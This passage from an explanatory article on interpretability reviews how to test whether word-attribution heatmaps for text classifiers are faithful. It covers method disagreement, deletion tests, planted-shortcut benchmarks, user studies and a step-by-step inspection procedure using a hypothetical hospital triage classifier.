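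The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and report how much better the real one does. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows why this comparison is useful. It found that automatic scores for how well people can interpret a model's internal features were good even for untrained networks.

We can use the randomised copy to estimate how often the method produces a sensible heatmap when there is nothing to explain, which is the number usually missing from the likelihood ratio. If "symptoms" is dark red for the random network too, its colour in the real heatmap is hardly evidence that the real network relies on that word.

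### When methods disagree

Different methods can produce conflicting heatmaps for the same text and model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares several methods on a film review sentence that contains the name "eastwood". A gradient method gave "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate certain names with good reviews could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

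Any of these heatmaps could have seemed correct on its own. Someone who saw only the gradient heatmap might have said that Clint Eastwood's name suggests a good film, and someone who saw only LIME's might have been pleased that the classifier ignored names.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. Their settings also matter, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces some misreadings to the choice of neutral baseline in methods like integrated gradients. But if two methods are both meant to rank words by their importance to the prediction, and one puts "eastwood" first while the other puts it last, at least one of them does not measure what it is meant to. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many methods share most of their arithmetic. For example, LRP and gradient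 times input agree on simple networks whether or not either is a good explanation.

Heatmaps also differ between models that make the same predictions. Zafar and colleagues compared models that differed only in the random starting values of their top layers. The models agreed on most texts, yet their most important words overlapped by only 56% to 68% (the first column of overlaps). Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the attribution methods because they think equivalent models should get equivalent explanations.

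That seems too strict. Two models can classify a review as positive for different reasons, especially when it contains five words of praise and any two would be enough for that label. The models are equivalent only if they agree on every possible input, including the same review with some of the praise removed. If they rely on different words, a faithful method should give them different heatmaps. The finding is still a good reason not to treat one model's heatmap as a fact about the text.

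Disagreement can also be deliberate, since people can train a model to give misleading heatmaps while its predictions stay almost the same.

### Attractive examples

In a paper or a sales presentation, somebody has chosen which heatmap to show, unlike in the cases so far. Suppose an unfaithful method gives a sensible heatmap for only one document in five. The chance that it gives at least one sensible heatmap in ten documents is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Even a perfect method cannot exceed 100%, so a sensible heatmap picked from ten has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1. The method's low success rate would have been easy to spot in a random sample.

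Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models. One in three supported the method with anecdotal evidence alone, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five included a user study.

These figures cover explanations of all kinds, not just text heatmaps, and practice may have improved since 2020. Researchers can also have honest reasons for choosing an example. A clear one teaches the reader what a heatmap is, and Arras and colleagues had a good reason to choose a post about sick astronauts. But both classifiers had also got that post right, and a classifier is more likely to have used sensible words when its answer is correct. To use examples as evidence, researchers would have to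 draw the documents at random before looking at any heatmaps, and then show all of them.

### Should plausibility count at all?

Plausibility still matters in a heatmap. People need to be able to make sense of an explanation, and *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that they can't unless it is plausible to them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists plausibility as a desirable property because plausible explanations are easier to interpret and accept.

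*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may sometimes be better off with an explanation that fits their situation than with one that follows the algorithm closely. Users in the study could not understand technically correct explanations and asked for concrete examples from their own work. But an expert consulted for the study warned that in medicine a false explanation could be "more fatal".

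People have also found real faults by inspecting heatmaps, usually because a heatmap was surprising. Bastings and colleagues list several from image classification, including medical systems that relied on marks made by doctors and a classifier that recognised horses by the watermarks on the photographs. The atheism classifier's reliance on "Posting" and "Host" is another example. A surprising heatmap is in one respect better evidence than a sensible one, because a method that merely favours topical words would never pick out a watermark or a header. Noise might pick one out, so a surprising heatmap still needs a second check, but it shows the developer exactly what to check. Counting how often "Posting" occurs in each class, for example, takes only a few minutes.

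Researchers disagree about using plausibility to score attribution methods, for instance by comparing their highlights with words that people have marked. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this a pitfall. It argues that what people know about medicine or films is independent of the model, so the comparison reveals nothing about how the model works and gives a low score to a method that faithfully shows a model working in a strange way. This goes slightly too far, because the comparison is informative when there is separate evidence that the model uses the words people would use. Without such evidence, the objection is hard to answer.

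Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to designing explanations to be plausible. People read an explanation to understand how the model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, so designing for plausibility does not serve their purpose. Nauta and colleagues report a related worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match what users already expect.

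Plausibility is also hard to measure well. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that studies often compare an explanation with a single human one, although several may be equally valid, and that the result depends on whom they ask. For example, a nurse and a radiologist could both be right in marking different words in the same letter.

Plausibility seems worth measuring when choosing between two displays of the same scores, or between methods that have already done well on tests of faithfulness. Choosing a method by plausibility before those tests can lead a developer to pick the wrong one. If the hospital's classifier relies on "Ward 7", a faithful heatmap will poorly match the words the doctors marked, while one that highlights "chest pain" will match them perfectly. A developer who compared the two methods by plausibility would therefore keep the one that hid the classifier's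 fault.

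## Tests that can contradict a heatmap

If a heatmap colours "chest pain" dark red, the classifier should rate the letter as less urgent when those words are removed. This prediction can be wrong even if the heatmap looks sensible. Researchers test heatmaps by checking such predictions. Some delete words and rerun the model, some build cases where they already know the answer, and some measure what people can do with the heatmap.

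### Deleting words in order of relevance

Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on the 4,963 newsgroup posts in their test set that had at least 100 tokens. They scored each post's words once, then deleted up to 50 of them one after another by setting their embeddings to zero. As the words disappeared, they reclassified the posts and recorded the accuracy. They did this in three settings:

| Posts | Target | Words deleted first | If the scores are right, accuracy should |
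|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | The correct class | Highest relevance | Fall quickly from 100% |
| Misclassified | The correct class | Lowest relevance | Rise quickly from 0% |
| Misclassified | The class the network chose | Highest relevance | Rise quickly from 0% |

Accuracy can only fall from 100% and only rise from 0%, so deleting almost any words would produce some change in the expected direction. Arras and colleagues therefore also deleted words in random order, averaging the results over ten runs. A method whose curve was no steeper than the random one would have failed. Some random deletions could have had no effect because they removed words missing from the word2vec table, whose embeddings were already zero. The researchers checked this by excluding those words, which made almost no difference.

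Deleting words according to their LRP scores changed the accuracy more than deleting them by sensitivity analysis or at random. This held in all three settings and for networks that process one, two or three words at a time.

In the first setting, the networks that process two or three words at a time lost accuracy faster than the one-word network. Arras and colleagues suggest that deleting a word also makes its neighbours harder for these networks to interpret. The steepness of a curve therefore depends on the model as well as the heatmap, so the test can be used to compare two methods on one model but not to compare two models. Arras and colleagues left out the linear classifier for a similar reason, since removing a word from a bag of words is not the same as zeroing an embedding.

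### Why the order matters

A test that deletes the words with the highest relevance first checks only the red words. A blue word is supposed to have lowered the target's score, so removing it should raise that score. In "The nurse treated the dizzy astronaut", "astronaut" had a relevance of −0.8 for medicine. Without it, the medicine score should rise from 2.4 to about 3.2. If the score stayed the same or fell, "astronaut" should not have been blue.

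The second setting tests this on real posts. When Arras and colleagues deleted the words with the most negative LRP scores, many misclassified posts moved to the correct class. Deleting the words that sensitivity analysis scored lowest had less effect than deleting words at random. Sensitivity analysis gives no negative scores, so its lowest are mostly zeros. These zeros correctly mark words that hardly affect the network, but its scores could not identify the words that counted against the correct class.

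*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also deletes tokens from the inputs of language models in both orders and reports the gap between the two curves. The gap is a useful summary because a method must rank tokens well at both ends to get a large one. However, when the most relevant tokens are deleted first, the paper treats a larger area under the probability curve as better, even though a probability that falls quickly leaves a small area. This makes sense only if the curve shows the probability lost.

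### Text unlike anything in training

The usual objection to deletion tests is that they damage the text. A post with 50 of its 100 words missing is unlike the text the network was trained on, so the network's accuracy may fall because of the gaps themselves. The same objection applies to masking tokens to remove a language model's error.

Random deletion makes just as many gaps, which answers part of the objection. But it is a weak control because it mostly removes words like "the" and "of". Deleting the rarest words in each post first would probably beat it too, without using the model at all. That would be a stricter control, since it would show whether LRP's scores reflect anything about the network beyond which words are topical.

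The replacement for a deleted word also matters. Bastings and colleagues used LIME to look for words they had planted in film reviews and knew BERT relied on. In one test, LIME's precision was 0.88 when it replaced removed words with the placeholder for unknown words, but only 0.62 with the placeholder for hidden words. They suspect this is because only the unknown-word placeholder had appeared during BERT's fine-tuning. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations, which makes the comparison fair but leaves the damaged text just as unnatural.

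Sun adds that deletion may remove context the model needs, and that each test covers only one kind of dependence between the highlighted words and the prediction. Deleting the highlighted words shows whether the model can make the prediction without them, and keeping only those words shows whether they are enough, so a heatmap can pass one test and fail the other.

### Keeping the same number of words

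A newer kind of deletion test uses the scores instead of their order. It scales them to between 0 and 1 and keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being kept. If the heatmap is right, the model should give nearly the same output from the remaining words.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a serious flaw in this test, which is that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text. These are some of the results for film reviews with a Llama model:

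| Source of the scores | Average number of words kept | Result (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Size of the gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |

Random numbers beat every established method in the comparison because they left the model four times as much to read, or more.

The paper's solution is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target π:

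(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. Suppose a method gives two words 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the target is 0.60. Taking square roots (α = 0.5) gives 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.60 and leave the words in the same order. The test then repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

With this correction, random numbers came last on the film reviews. On average across five datasets, they also came last at keeping the words the Llama model needed. The results were less clear when the test removed high-scoring words instead. Random numbers averaged 0.779, slightly ahead of attention weights at 0.768. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first with 0.919.

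Those averages depend heavily on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times as large as most of the others. Without it, attention weights average 0.57, Grad-ELLM 0.55 and random numbers 0.50, so attention overtakes both random numbers and Grad-ELLM, which had led.

On short film reviews, most methods were better than random scores at keeping useful words only when the test kept roughly 50% to 65% of the text. The paper leaves open whether the model needs that much context or the methods put their top words in the wrong order. If the model needs the context, the test is too harsh, but if the order is wrong, the heatmap is wrong about the few darkest words, which are the ones readers mostly look at.

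The correction equalizes the amount of damage but does not remove it, as the paper acknowledges. Zeroed embeddings may still be unlike any natural text.

### Planted shortcuts

Another approach is to make a model rely on a word and then see whether the heatmap finds it. Bastings and colleagues did this in 2021 with film reviews and toxic comments. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of some texts, set the labels of those copies according to the tokens, and added them to the training data. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

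- a single token that determines the label;
- a token that determines the label only if a second token is also present;
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

Before looking at any scores, the researchers checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. They used new texts that all contained the shortcut and almost nothing else that could reveal the label. The models got at least 99.7% of these right, while models trained on the original data got 50%.

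They then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method put at the top of its ranking. For a single token, the method had to rank it first. For two tokens, it had to put both in the top two to score 1. These are the results for short film reviews, with an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and BERT:

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
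|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

In 71% of the reviews, gradient times input on BERT missed a token that decided the label by itself, but it was perfect at the same task on the LSTM. The size of the gradient was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it scored about 0.50 for two-token shortcuts, the score a method would get by always finding one token and missing the other. A developer who saw either method succeed on one model would have been wrong to trust it on the other.

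Small changes in settings also affected precision. The integrated gradients in the table use placeholder tokens as the baseline. When the baseline was padding (the filler that makes texts equally long), precision on BERT's ordered pairs fell from 0.71 to 0.14. Averaging the numbers in a gradient instead of measuring its size lowered precision on BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4.

The gradient's size did surprisingly well on BERT, given that it had done poorly when Zafar and colleagues compared trained models with partly randomised ones. The two tests measure different things, so a method can find an overwhelmingly strong cue and still colour ordinary words in much the same way whether or not the model has learned the task.

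The main weakness of planted shortcuts is that a made-up token that always determines the label is much easier to spot than a natural cue like "henry", which competes with other evidence. Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and they got very similar results. But they trained each model only once and did not test LRP, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a guide to choosing a method.

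### Subjects and verbs

The 2025 subject-verb benchmark of Arras and colleagues uses natural sentences instead. In "The keys to the old cabinet are on the table", "keys" should rank high as a reason for choosing "are" over "is". A parser, a program that analyses grammar, found the subjects. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
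|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| LRP with constant attention | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

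Within each model family, the methods ranked in much the same order on the larger model as on the smaller one. On BERT, the size of the gradient did well and gradient times input did badly, as in the test with planted shortcuts. Because the two tests are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that either result is an accident of the test's design.

An answer key can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark with the small GPT-2, on a scale where 1 means that the subject always ranks first. Arras and colleagues found 0.81 and attribute the difference to the faulty key. If they are right, many heatmaps that the earlier benchmark counted as errors were correct. Their own parser also makes mistakes, though they doubt that these affect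 the comparison much.

But Llama may not use the subject to choose the verb, even though English requires the two to agree. In "These keys to the old cabinet are on the table", the word "These" already shows that the subject is plural. A model that relied on "These" would choose "are", and the test would fail a faithful heatmap that coloured "These" and left "keys" pale. BERT can also use the words after the verb. A correct verb therefore doesn't show which words the model used.

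Even AttnLRP on the smaller Llama model gave the subject only 39% of the positive relevance, compared with 13% for random scores. The benchmark cannot show whether the rest is noise or belongs to other words that the model used. Researchers could test this by changing "keys" to "key" and, separately, "These" to "The", and measuring how far each change moves the target. The benchmark is good at exposing methods that rank the subject no better than chance, but without this step, a difference between 78% and 88% is hard to interpret.

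### Answers taken from a supplied text

Prompts often include a text for the language model to answer from, and readers would like a heatmap to show whether the model used it. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether heatmaps show this, using texts that contradict what the model has learned. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If a model that would otherwise answer "Newport" says "Ankara", the answer must have come from the passage. Sun's 2026 thesis includes the study.

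The researchers tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, using one passage or two. They compared word ablation, integrated gradients, attention weights from the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) that most favours the model's answer over the alternative, and colours the words by that head's attention.

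To see whether the highlights were informative, they took the five highest scores in each passage and measured how much these reduced the uncertainty about where the answer came from. They also checked how high the answer word ranked. Here, 1 means first place and 0.33 means third:

| Method | Uncertainty removed, passage or memory | Uncertainty removed, which of two passages | Rank of the answer word, one passage |
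|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |
| Word ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | less than the two above | 0.310 |
| Attention weights | about 9% | less than the two above | 0.147 |

Integrated gradients show why this test is useful. Their scores for the passage were much the same whether the model had taken its answer from the passage or answered from memory. When the answer did come from the passage, they ranked the answer word high, so a reader who saw "Ankara" in red would have been satisfied with the heatmap.

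With two long passages, word ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. The pattern held when the researchers swapped the passages. Sun and colleagues caution that the preference may partly reflect the models' own sensitivity to position. But the two groups of methods favour opposite positions on the same models, so at least one group must be adding its own bias.

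They also looked at 200 cases in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer word was not among the top five. The highlights often fell on punctuation or words like "The" in short passages, and on names and descriptions next to the answer in longer ones. Some were mostly on question words such as "Who", which don't show where the answer came from.

MechLight did best overall, but the comparison favours it. It picks one head if the model gave the passage's answer and another if the model answered from memory, so its scores can reveal the source through the choice of head. It also needs to know the competing answers in advance, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

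Sun and colleagues were surprised that integrated gradients and attention did so badly, because both had scored well on faithfulness tests that remove or keep words. Elsewhere, they treat the better results of MechLight and ablation as a sign that faithfulness and usefulness go together, which is hard to reconcile with that surprise. The safer conclusion is that a method's good score on these tests doesn't guarantee that people can use its heatmaps to answer a different question, such as whether the model read the passage.

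### Predicting what the model will do

If a heatmap helps people understand a model, they should become better at predicting its output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students worked with either a model that classified film reviews or one that predicted people's incomes from tabular data.

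In the first test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the second test, they saw an input and the classifier's output, and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. The classifier was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed just by judging the reviews themselves.

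Across both tests, LIME improved the students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the income data. On film reviews, the improvement was 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9.6 points either way, so LIME could have been useful, made no difference, or done some harm. None of the other four kinds of explanation clearly helped with the reviews either.

One example shows how LIME could fail. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the students had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. The five words in LIME's explanation all had weights below 0.04, while a constant not tied to any word had 0.91. The new sentence changed three of those five words, but their weights gave the students no reason to expect that this would reverse the label.

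When asked whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", the students gave LIME an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 for film reviews, the highest of the five methods. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

These results look much worse than those of Feldhus and colleagues, but participants in the Feldhus study saw the heatmap of the same review whose verdict they had to guess. The colours can reveal the verdict they support, and so can the review itself when the model is usually right. *InterroLang* (2023) has a similar weakness, because its participants could see explanations of each prediction before guessing it. Four of its six participants had also co-written the paper. Such studies test whether people can work out a prediction from its own explanation, while Hase and Bansal tested whether people learned something that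 applied to other texts.

Their test has limits too. Students had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and the edited reviews were often in odd English. The students also saw LIME's words with numeric weights instead of a heatmap, which might have been easier or harder to use.

### Finding faults nobody mentioned

Developers often use heatmaps to look for faults they don't yet know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether this works for images. They trained some classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to an image changed its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

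They then compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal classifiers in three situations:

- When they knew the cue and the image contained it, the heatmaps could reveal a tag or stripes but were less effective for the blur.
- When the image did not contain the cue, the heatmaps did not reliably distinguish a faulty classifier from a normal one.
- When the image contained the cue but the classifier was normal, the heatmaps sometimes suggested wrongly that it relied on the cue.

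The hospital's letters illustrate the second result. If a classifier relies on "Ward 7", a heatmap of a letter from Ward 3 cannot colour those words because they aren't in the letter.

The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and only some of them knew about the possible cues. None of the explanations helped the others recognise a classifier that relied on a cue. Heatmaps didn't help the people who knew about the cues either. The only explanation that helped them came from a method that measures a model's reliance on a named concept, and it helped only when the cue was visible.

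Ribeiro and colleagues got a much better result with text, but their participants compared two classifiers side by side, on posts full of suspicious header words. A developer usually has one classifier and doesn't know which documents contain the problem. Text may still be easier than images in one respect, because a reader can recognise a coloured "Posting" as a word, but a blurred background has no obvious shape.

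*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It also compares explanations from models with and without the cue. This is a sensible way to evaluate a method, but a developer who already had a model without the cue would have little need to search for the fault.

Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who suspect that a model relies on a visible cue to make heatmaps of inputs that contain the cue, with the class it favours as the target. These heatmaps can confirm a suspicion, but the developer needs another source for it, such as word counts or a list of the model's errors.

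### An inspection procedure

The results of these tests suggest a way to inspect heatmaps that gives them a chance to be wrong. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its classifier relies on symptoms:

1. Choose the letters by a rule before making any heatmaps. A random sample is a good start, but it can miss rare cues. If 2% of letters come from Ward 7, there is a 67% chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of them. The developers should therefore add a fixed number of letters from every ward, as well as some that the classifier got wrong. They should also settle the target and the colour scale at this point.
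2. Write down what to expect. For each letter, a doctor marks the words that should matter if the classifier relies on symptoms. The developers also note which result would change their minds, for example that changing the ward moves the probability of "urgent" by more than five points.
3. Mix in control heatmaps without labels. One control can come from a copy of the classifier with random weights, and another can simply colour the rarest words. If the doctor finds these as convincing as the real heatmaps, the appearance of the real ones is not evidence of anything.
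4. Edit the highlighted words and run the classifier again. Replacing "Ward 7" with "Ward 3" leaves an ordinary letter, which largely avoids the objection to deleted words. The developers should make the same kind of edit to words that the heatmap left blank, because a blank word is also a prediction.

The last step might produce these results (the numbers are invented):

| Letter | Probability of "urgent" |
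|---|---|
| Severe chest pain since Monday. Ward 7 | 96% |
| Severe chest pain since Monday. Ward 3 | 35% |
| Mild back pain since Monday. Ward 7 | 93% |
| Mild back pain since Monday. Ward 3 | 4% |

Changing the ward in the first letter lowered the probability by 61 points, while changing the symptom lowered it by only three. These results would be strong evidence against a heatmap that coloured "chest pain" and left "Ward 7" blank. But the classifier does respond to symptoms. In letters from Ward 3, the same change of symptom lowers the probability by 31 points. The first three letters don't show this because the symptom has little effect when the letter says "Ward 7", so the developers would have missed it if they had edited only one phrase at a time.
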